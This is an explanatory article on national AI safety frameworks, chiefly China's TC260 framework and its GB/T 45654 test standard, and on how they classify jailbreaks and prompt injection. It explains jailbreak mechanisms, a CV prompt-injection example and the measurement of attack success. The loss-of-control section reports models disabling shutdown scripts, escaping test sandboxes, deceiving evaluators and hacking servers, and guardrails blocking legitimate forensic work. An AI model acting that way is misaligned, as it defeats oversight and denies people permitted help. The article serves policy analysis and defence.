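# National AI safety frameworks: how governments list the risks of large language models and treat misuse through jailbreaks

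## What a national AI safety framework is and where jailbreaks fit

A national AI safety framework is a government-backed document, or set of documents, that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and sets out who should do what about them. China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and South Korea have published such frameworks, as has the European Union, which makes law for its member states. Much of their content now concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and use other software to carry out tasks.

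Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Any framework that covers language models has to classify jailbreaks, and the classification largely determines who is responsible for addressing them.

### The usual parts, and their legal force

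TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) has a fairly typical structure for a national AI safety framework. TC260 is the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards. The framework starts with principles, then classifies risks, matches technical measures to them, adds broader governance measures and ends with guidelines for those who develop and use AI.

A framework's principles tend to be too general to decide much, so more depends on its risk taxonomy, an ordered list of risk categories with a rule for what belongs in each. In 2024, TC260 sorted risks by origin, separating those inherent in the technology from those that come from its application. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how the harm comes about: malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic risks" such as disruption of the labour market. The report is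 a scientific review by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, so anyone comparing two lists has to compare the rules for their categories as well as the labels.

A framework can assign duties to actors (developers, service providers, users) or to stages in a system's life. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the second version of China's framework switched from actors to stages and added five grades of risk. Testing is often the least developed part of a framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) highlight the second version's call for a national safety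 assessment system and add that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere.

Frameworks also differ in legal force. Guidance consists of recommendations that nobody is required to follow. China's framework is guidance, as is the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A technical standard sets requirements detailed enough to test a product against. It may be voluntary, but a regulator can make compliance a condition of offering a service. One example is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025. Binding law creates duties that a state can enforce. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and a code of practice gives developers guidance on how to comply with it.

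A document in one of these categories can lead to documents in another. Four months after the first Chinese framework, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does, so non-binding guidance in a Chinese document may become a requirement the following year.

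### Jailbreak, prompt injection, misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, and it can happen without a jailbreak. For example, a fraudster can ask for a polite payment reminder without triggering the model's safeguards, then send it to a thousand strangers. Jailbreaks are also used for red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Red teamers jailbreak models to find weaknesses before criminals do, which is not misuse.

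Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The user is the victim in this case, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning uses the term more broadly, calling the hidden-text case "indirect" prompt injection and including a "direct" kind in which the user is the attacker. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing frameworks because it separates two situations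 in which different people need protection.

### Why jailbreaks work

The standard explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A language model is trained first to continue text, then to follow instructions, then to refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* proposes that this training leaves two weaknesses that jailbreaks can exploit.

Researchers called one explanation for jailbreaks "competing objectives." An attacker can word a request so that refusing it would conflict with the model's training to follow instructions or continue text naturally. In one family of attacks, the user added harmless-looking style rules that ruled out the usual forms of refusal. When the researchers inverted those rules, the model gave no restricted answer to any request in the set, which is decent evidence that the attacks worked because of the conflict.

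The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the general training before it, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding or a less common language without having learned to refuse it in that form. Attacks exploiting these two weaknesses succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, against models that included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

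Those models are long out of date, but the explanation is still in use. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, sorts attacks into the same two categories and notes that new ones keep appearing. Wei and colleagues also concluded that larger models will not fix the problem by themselves, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simple filter cannot catch a request that only the model can understand.

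Developers put filters around their models, which help considerably. *Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 newspaper guide to jailbreaks, reports that Anthropic's classifiers, which screen both requests and answers, cut the success rate across 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The remaining 4.4% are difficult to stop because a filter has to recognise bad content in whatever form it comes. David C, writing about prompt injection, points out that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack that a list of forbidden phrases would catch.

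Bengio and colleagues give the broadest picture of current safeguards, using evidence published before December 2025. Attacks have become harder. Many leading models resist most well-known methods, and developers increasingly use defence-in-depth, which combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and user monitoring. But attacks still succeed, and one crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show that the success rate of prompt injection within ten attempts has fallen over time but remains fairly high. Adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on known attacks, tends to lag behind new ones. Bengio and colleagues add that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so a government that relies on disclosure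 has uneven information.

### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. This rate depends at least as much on the tester's choices as on the model. The tester chooses the requests, the attack, the number of tries, and the judge (a person, a list of phrases or another AI model) that decides what counts as success.

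The number of tries has the largest effect. If a request has probability *p* of succeeding on one try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that with *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this chance is about 98%. They chose 392 because Huang and colleagues had picked the most promising of 392 responses per request for their own attack but taken a single response for a rival, and then reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older Llama model 50 times each at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model,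 under a slightly different judge.

Some requests labelled harmful in test sets are harmless, and a model that answers them usefully gets a worse score. In one published set of 160 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests under political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two.

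In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) held the requests fixed and varied the attack and the judge. On two older open models, an attack that searches for text to add to the request succeeded about 5% of the time, according to a single human annotator whose labels are a reference point more than a final answer. Eight automated judges gave that attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7% on identical outputs, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker. Under all eight, an attack that alters the model's internals scored at least 58 percentage points higher. Some of the disagreement between judges was error, such as when one flagged refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. Some came from measuring success in different ways, either by whether the model did what the user asked or by whether the output could hurt anyone. Of the 76 red-teaming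 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm.

Even a judge with a respectable overall record can mislead. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is then

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on system A, but 90% and 30% on system B, the reported rates are 46% and 60%. System B looks less safe, although the judge's errors account for the whole difference.

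A government rule such as "no more than 5% of attacks may succeed" therefore means little until someone specifies all four choices. Red teaming is still useful without a success rate. One working jailbreak proves that a vulnerability exists, and a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, is a serious finding whatever the rate. Failing to find a jailbreak is weaker evidence that none exists. NIST cautions that evaluations may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find.

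### Three places for a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a means to a harm, such as malware, poison or whatever else the attacker wanted. NIST's taxonomy reflects this by grouping attacks of this kind under "misuse enablement" without specifying the misuse, since much the same techniques serve for many kinds. A list of harms therefore has no obvious place for jailbreaks, and its writers have to decide whether to treat a jailbreak as a flaw in the model, a form of malicious use, or a test that every safeguard must pass.

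Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from an AI developer. A customer jailbreaks the chatbot and obtains working ransomware from it.

If jailbreaks count as a flaw in the model, the developer must repair that flaw through further training or better filters, whether or not anyone ever uses what the jailbreak produces. The drawback is that a jailbreak that produces a rude limerick falls in the same category as one that produces ransomware. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that severity should depend on consequences, and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has begun to rate jailbreaks on that basis.

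If the jailbreak counts as malicious use, the customer is the wrongdoer, and the burden shifts mostly to the retailer, which is best placed to observe the customer. The retailer would have to keep records, notice suspicious conversations, close the account and perhaps inform the police. The developer may have broken no rule. The law treats most tools this way, but much of this response comes after the ransomware has been made.

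Under the remaining approach, the list includes AI-assisted cyberattacks but not jailbreaks. Before release, the developer must show that its safeguards against cyber misuse hold up when skilled people try to break them. Several AI companies already promise something similar in their safety policies. According to Bengio and colleagues, these policies commonly require developers to reassess the remaining risk once safeguards are in place, often with the help of red teaming. This approach ties the effort to the size of the harm, but somebody has to run the test and set the pass mark, which the other two approaches can avoid. The test is also subject to every problem with attack success rates.

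Frameworks can mix these approaches. According to the summary in Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), the second Chinese framework lists adversarial attacks under technical issues, and malicious exploitation and help with crime under application and societal risks. One jailbreak could fall into both categories, with a different party responsible in each.

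### Open-weight models

All of this assumes that users reach the model through a company. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its users need not go through one. Bengio and colleagues estimate that by late 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so this is a large exception.

A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines. Rules against malicious use are also harder to enforce, because a person who runs the model at home has no account to suspend and leaves no records with a provider. A test of the safeguards on release day shows little about the model a month later, since a user can remove the refusals with some further training and then doesn't need a jailbreak. Closed models can be affected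 too, because attackers can develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model, where they have full access, and NIST notes that such attacks sometimes work on closed systems.

Changing what the model knows or what the test examines can still work. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing dangerous material from the training data resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Before releasing open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high risk. This tests the model with its safeguards already gone, which is arguably the right test for a product that anyone can alter. Bengio and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for the harm when a stranger has modified the model.

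## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a guidance document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026.

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC guided all three versions. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, did most of the organising for version 2.0, whose acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the state news agency's website, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters but doesn't mention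 CNCERT. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, 26 institutes, universities and companies were involved.

The framework is voluntary, but companies have reasons to follow it. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law, said in a state television interview that regulators can measure companies against it and that customers may place more trust in companies that follow it (republished by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that the CAC has been slow to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence through these yearly updates. The framework also has a foreign audience. A foreign ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 the day after its release, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance*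 (2026).

### The risk list

TC260 sorts risks into three classes by source. Inherent risks come from defects in the models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI mistakenly, excessively or maliciously, and the Chinese text has a separate word for each of these three kinds of use. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI escaping human control.

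Sources disagree about how many risk classes the earlier versions had. SESEC says version 2.0 added the derivative class, whereas Geopolitechs finds all three classes in version 1.0. They differ mostly over headings, because version 1.0 already mentioned employment and AI competing with humans for control, and version 2.0 put such matters in a separate class.

The table gives the inherent class of version 3.0 in full, the first three groups of the application class, and the scope of the derivative class.

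| Class | Group | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models | Hallucination; unreliable safety mechanisms; injection attacks; behaviour that departs from expectations |
| Inherent | Algorithms | Poor explainability; bias and discrimination; weak robustness |
| Inherent | Data | Unsuitable training content; unclear sources; poor labelling; poisoning; improper handling of data; false output about individuals; flawed synthetic data |
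| Inherent | Computing and running environment | Insecure computing facilities; insecure components; supply-chain cut-offs |
| Application | Agents | Abuse of identities and permissions; faulty reasoning and planning; hijacked or poisoned tools; corrupted or stolen memory |
| Application | Embodied AI, such as robots | Faulty perception; physical accidents; harm from close contact with people; failures that spread through groups of machines |
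| Application | Cybersecurity | Spread of attack capability; defences that lag behind; attacks that AI starts by itself |
| Derivative | Society, environment, culture, ethics | Disruption of social structures and norms; environmental effects; escape from human control |

The list has grown quickly. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in all of version 2.0, and the first seven rows of this table already contain 28. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software) and embodied AI each have their own group for the first time. According to Wen, this is because large models have moved since late 2025 from answering questions to acting, so what an agent does online now has effects in the physical world.

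TC260 includes among its supply-chain risks the use of export controls by "some countries" to cut others off from chips and software. This is a complaint about foreign trade policy, and it is hard to see how it counts as a defect inherent in AI. OhmyNews considers it the most striking clause in the document, and also notes entries on "cognitive warfare" and on illegal information that threatens ideological security. It interprets the Chinese list as being about technology escaping the order of state and society, whereas American debate is about technology escaping human beings.

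### How the text describes jailbreaks

The framework describes jailbreaks most clearly under "injection attacks", one of the model risks. Attackers insert malicious instructions into the input, "leading the model to bypass safety guardrails and output illegal information" (引导模型绕过安全护栏输出违法信息). The entry does not use the usual Chinese word for a jailbreak, 越狱 (literally "prison break").

The entry that covers inserting malicious instructions also covers adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model makes a mistake, and attackers who tamper with a model's weights or plant a backdoor. Its wording does not depend on who the attacker is, so it applies both to a customer who talks a chatbot out of its rules and to a stranger who hides text in a web page for the chatbot to read. The entry therefore merges jailbreaks with prompt injection. Parts of prompt injection also appear elsewhere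 in the list, since data poisoning includes tampering with web pages and with an agent's memory, and the agent risks include hijacked goals.

In a neighbouring entry, TC260 attributes unreliable safety mechanisms to insufficient alignment during training, which means the model has not properly learned the safety rules. This resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. The entry has no equivalent of their other explanation, competing objectives. The omission matters because more safety training of the same kind would help with mismatched generalisation but might not help with competing objectives.

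The entry mentions only one result of an injection attack, illegal information. This fits Chinese regulation generally. According to Sheehan and Singer, control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of the country's binding AI rules. A jailbroken agent can also take actions, which the framework covers in a separate box on autonomous cyberattacks. It states that where a model's constraints, its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) and live monitoring are all weak, a bypass of the safety mechanisms can lead directly to real operations.

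Criminal use is among the application risks. The entry on the spread of attack capability describes attackers who carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, but it does not mention bypassing safeguards. Weapons knowledge has been listed as an application risk since version 1.0. The version 2.0 entry reads "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", so it covers knowledge getting out by any route.

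In the earlier example of a retailer whose customer jailbreaks a chatbot and obtains ransomware, version 3.0 classes the jailbreak as an inherent risk and the ransomware attack as an application risk. The framework's principles call for developers, service providers and users to have separate responsibilities, but the entry on injection attacks mentions only the attacker, so the developer and the retailer could each read it as the other's responsibility.

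### The countermeasures

The chapter on technical measures follows the structure of the chapter on risks, with one part for each class of risk. At a finer level, the framework matches specific risks with specific measures. The pairs below are the most relevant to misuse. The first three come from version 2.0 and the last from an appendix on agents in version 3.0.

| Risk | Measure |
|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge reaching extremists or terrorists | Exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training |
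| Flaws that spread from open-source and foundation models | Strengthen the assessment of how such flaws spread |
| Loss of human control | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Agents that exceed their authority | A unique identity for each agent, the fewest permissions it needs, and human approval of high-risk operations |

Excluding weapons data from training is the most concrete of these measures. It would reduce what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, since a model that never learned how to make a nerve agent can provide less help, but it would not make the model's refusals harder to bypass. The protection also lasts when someone removes the refusals from an open-weight model, which is why Bengio and colleagues rate the method well against tampering.

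How much less the attacker gains is uncertain, and the best recent evidence comes from cyberattacks. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. The filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor.

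Filtering reduced the score by about a tenth. Hacking may be unusually hard to filter out, because a model that is very good at programming can work out a lot of it unaided. Knowledge of a weapon that depends on obscure laboratory details might be easier to keep out of a model. But general chemistry and biology are also useful to a weapon maker, and no developer is going to remove those.

Version 2.0 of the framework identifies a second gap in data exclusion. It warns that extremists might acquire weapons knowledge through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Even a model with clean training data can find a dangerous document and explain it. Data exclusion also does not help against jailbreaks aimed at fraud or harassment, because these need little more than fluent language.

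Geopolitechs lists adversarial training among the technical measures in version 2.0 of the framework, though such training tends to lag behind new jailbreaks. Version 2.0 also has more than thirty guidelines for the stages of a system's life. The guidelines for development include a way to roll a model back to an earlier version, which would help if an update weakened its refusals. Those for operation include keeping logs, which help only after an attack.

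For agents, limits on permissions are probably the most useful measure in the framework, because they work even when a jailbreak succeeds. An agent without the authority to move money cannot move it, even if an attacker persuades it to try. The appendix in version 3.0 extends these controls to an agent's retirement, when the operator should withdraw its credentials and shut down any processes it has left running. OhmyNews compares the arrangement to personnel management, from hiring to departure.

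All of this needs testing, which an official from one of the bodies behind version 3.0 describes as incomplete in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the national radio website. The official, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still lacking and urgently needed, as were tests for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. China's separate test standard for generative AI services, which lists 31 risks, supplies some of the detail these checks require.

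### Grading a product

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework introduced a scheme that grades risk by the system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its application. Version 3.0 keeps these factors and calls for measures that match the grade, so not every product needs every measure. SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

A national pharmacy chain might offer 20 million customers an assistant that answers questions about medicines and can reorder prescriptions, with a pharmacist approving each order. Its level of intelligence is moderate, since it plans steps and uses other software but leaves the final decision to a person. The nature of the application raises the grade, because a wrong answer about a dose can injure someone. The scale also raises it, because one faulty update would reach millions of people at once.

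"Major" seems about right, though the pharmacist's approval could support an argument for "considerable". Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and it is meant for each sector's regulators to adapt. A health regulator would presumably have to decide how much weight to give the pharmacist's approval.

None of the three factors measures how well the safeguards work. Two versions of the pharmacy assistant would get the same grade even if an amateur could jailbreak one in five minutes and the other withstood professional red teamers for a week. This is defensible if the grade is meant to show how much is at stake, and therefore how strong the safeguards should be, but then a separate test is needed to establish whether they are that strong.

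The scheme is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights does not know in advance the nature or scale of the applications that will use it. A small model released for research might receive a low grade at release and be running in a thousand products a year later.

### Open-weight models and "malicious models"

Version 2.0 contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. It warned that defects in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" Anyone who receives a copy of a malicious model can use it without a jailbreak or any skill.

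The framework's only proposed countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer found this "unsatisfying", and their criticism is fair. Better assessment could help a company that builds on a flawed model in good faith, but it does nothing about malicious models, because the people who train them will not submit them for assessment. Sheehan and Singer still thought it significant that a Chinese government document acknowledged the risk at all.

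Version 3.0 states more bluntly that the safety mechanisms of open-source models may be "removed, weakened or bypassed" (解除、削弱或绕过) and that no developer can update or repair every copy. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, goes further in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calling the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

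The same entry in version 3.0 criticises closed models because their makers alone design the safety mechanisms, outsiders can hardly audit them, users cannot adjust them, and the mechanisms handle context poorly. A real case supports the last point, although the criticism may sound like a defence of China's mostly open-weight industry. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the guardrails misclassified the forensic work as an attack and blocked it. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

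Official policy supports both openness and security. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that "we must … encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a decision to back open weights whatever the risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi then called for stronger risk awareness and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing insists on development and security together, and has not yet decided how to balance them for open models. The preface to version 3.0, published two months after the speech, repeats Xi's call for risk awareness and secure, controllable AI almost word for word as its guiding principle.

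Firmer measures have come from outside the framework. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software vulnerabilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Alibaba presented its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. In December DeepSeek set conditions for its future releases, including restrictions on publishing the weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

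The timing suggests that the government was not responsible for all of this. Moonshot announced its filtered model about a week after the draft export rules appeared, and a company cannot retrain a model of that size in a week. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. Withholding weights and filtering data are stronger remedies than the assessment in version 2.0 because they take effect while the developer still controls the model.

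### Loss of control

The drafters have treated loss of control more seriously with each version. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, version 1.0 did not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. It also called for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages.

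Version 3.0 treats part of this future risk as a present one. It still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it now lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" as an inherent risk of today's models. The entry covers models that take system permissions without authorisation, bypass security protections, deceive their evaluators or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside it gives reported cases, including models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task and models that broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores.

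These cases complicate the framework's treatment of jailbreaks because the model bypasses the safeguards without an attacker. Input filters are of little use when the input is harmless. Limits on permissions, a secure sandbox and live monitoring work against both jailbreaks and these cases, which is a good reason to prioritise them over measures that only recognise hostile requests.

On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance towards frontier models that escape sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack real systems. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which reports the remark, also describes a policy issued in May 2026 by the CAC and two other government bodies, which requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard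 for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world.

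## China's test standard for generative AI services

TC260's framework leaves most of the detail on testing to a separate standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology: Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers training data, the model and how a company runs its service. Its drafters include CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as several companies that have to meet it, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

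### Filing

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must file it with the authorities under rules on generative AI that the CAC and six other government bodies issued in 2023. According to its introduction, GB/T 45654 supports this filing and mainly targets services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people.

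In February 2024, the Standardization Administration of China's committee TC260 released an earlier version that instructed providers to assess themselves against the document and submit the report when they filed. The company's legal representative had to sign, along with the people responsible for the safety assessment and its legal aspects. The 2025 version omits these instructions but keeps the link to filing.

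The duties fall on the "service provider", meaning anyone who offers generative AI to the public through an interactive or programmable interface. In the example of the retailer whose customer jailbreaks a chatbot, the retailer is clearly a provider. The developer probably is too, if it sells access to its model to the public. The standard therefore partly settles how responsibility is divided, which the framework leaves vague.

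A developer that only publishes a model's weights seems to fall outside the definition, because it runs no service. The 2024 version dealt with this indirectly by requiring anyone who built a service on another company's model to use one that had already been filed. The 2025 version has no such clause.

### The 31 risks

An appendix to GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number | Risks |
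|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism or social instability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity; belief; nationality; region; gender; age; occupation; health; other |
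| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property; breach of business ethics; disclosure of trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information; other |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Seriously inaccurate content; content that is not seriously wrong but is of no help to the user |

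The standard's list of risks has no separate entry for help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or for malware, help with cyberattacks, or fraud. An assessor could put ransomware under "other content prohibited by law" and instructions for making nerve gas under harm to health. But the standard doesn't require providers to test for either, since they could cover those two entries with questions about illegal gambling and fad diets.

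The 2024 version told providers to focus on the risk that generative AI might write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, and to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The 2025 version has no equivalent passage. The filing test does not specifically check for these dangers, but the Chinese authorities are still interested in them, since TC260's wider risk list includes weapons knowledge and the spread of attack capability.

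The rules on training data have the same gap. A provider must reject a data source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means content covered by the first 29 risks. A chemistry paper with dangerous details would probably pass. The standard that providers use when they file therefore doesn't include the framework's advice to keep weapons data out of training.

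The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". The drafters' own English title for the standard uses "security", but the translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less about deliberate abuse.

### The question banks

The provider writes three banks of test questions, draws a random sample from each and checks the model's answers. It must update the banks at least once a month.

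| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test content | 2,000 | 50 for each of the first 17 risks; 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 for human checkers; 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the first 17 risks | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 topics, such as Chinese history, geography, gender and health | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

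Only the 90% mark is in the main text of the standard. The other numbers are in an appendix labelled "for reference", although the 2024 version had them in its main text.

For the content bank, the minimums for individual risks add up to

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 850 + 280 = 1,130 questions.

The question bank needs 2,000 questions, so the provider can write the other 870 about whichever risks it likes. If it writes them all about age discrimination, that risk accounts for 920 of the 2,000 questions. If its model answers all 920 acceptably, it could give unacceptable answers to 200 of the remaining 1,080, nearly one in five, and still exactly meet the pass mark.

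The pass mark is also an average over all the risks, so a model can pass while doing very badly on one of them. If the provider of the pharmacy assistant with 20 million customers writes only the minimum number of questions about inaccurate and unhelpful answers, they make up 40 of the 2,000, and about 20 would appear in a sample of 1,000. The assistant could get all 20 wrong and lose only two percentage points. A sensible provider would write more questions about medicines, but the standard does not require it to.

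The samples are large enough to limit the role of luck. A model that would score 88% on a full bank of 2,000 questions will reach 90% on a random sample of 1,000 fewer than one time in 200. The company that wants to pass also chooses the questions, which is a much bigger problem than luck.

The bank of questions that a model should refuse has to cover only the first two groups, on core values and discrimination. These account for 340 of its 500 questions. A provider does not have to check whether its model refuses to help with stalking, stealing trade secrets or poisoning someone.

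The third bank is a good idea because, without it, a company could pass with a chatbot that refuses everything, and refusing any question about Chinese politics would be the easiest way to avoid a wrong answer. Nine of the 13 topics concern China itself, including its political system, beliefs and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to answer most questions on these topics while still avoiding the first group of risks.

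Since 2025 the question banks have also had to cover every language and medium that the service supports. This helps against jailbreaks in less common languages, but the standard sets no minimum for each language, so a few questions in Uyghur or Thai might be enough to comply.

### What bears on jailbreaks

The standard does not require any of the three banks to contain a jailbreak. The test method for the model's output does not mention adversarial prompts, and the rules for building the banks require a range of risks, languages and media, but not a range of attacks. The closest provision is in the section on training, which suggests a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs" as one measure. A provider could fill such a bank with jailbreaks and use it to improve the model, but it could also choose a different measure.

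The standard requires providers to monitor inputs continuously for malicious attacks, and gives injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks as examples. The 2024 version put this duty under service stability, and its examples were mostly ordinary attacks on websites, such as flooding a server with traffic. The new examples include attacks on the model itself. The assessment of this duty is weak, however, because nobody has to test the detection by attacking the model. An assessor only confirms that the provider's documents describe a monitoring system and a way of detecting attacks, and that logs exist.

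A separate clause requires the model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that "obviously" induce illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer all others. Read literally, the clause would have the model refuse crude jailbreaks but answer good ones, because good jailbreaks disguise what they are requesting.

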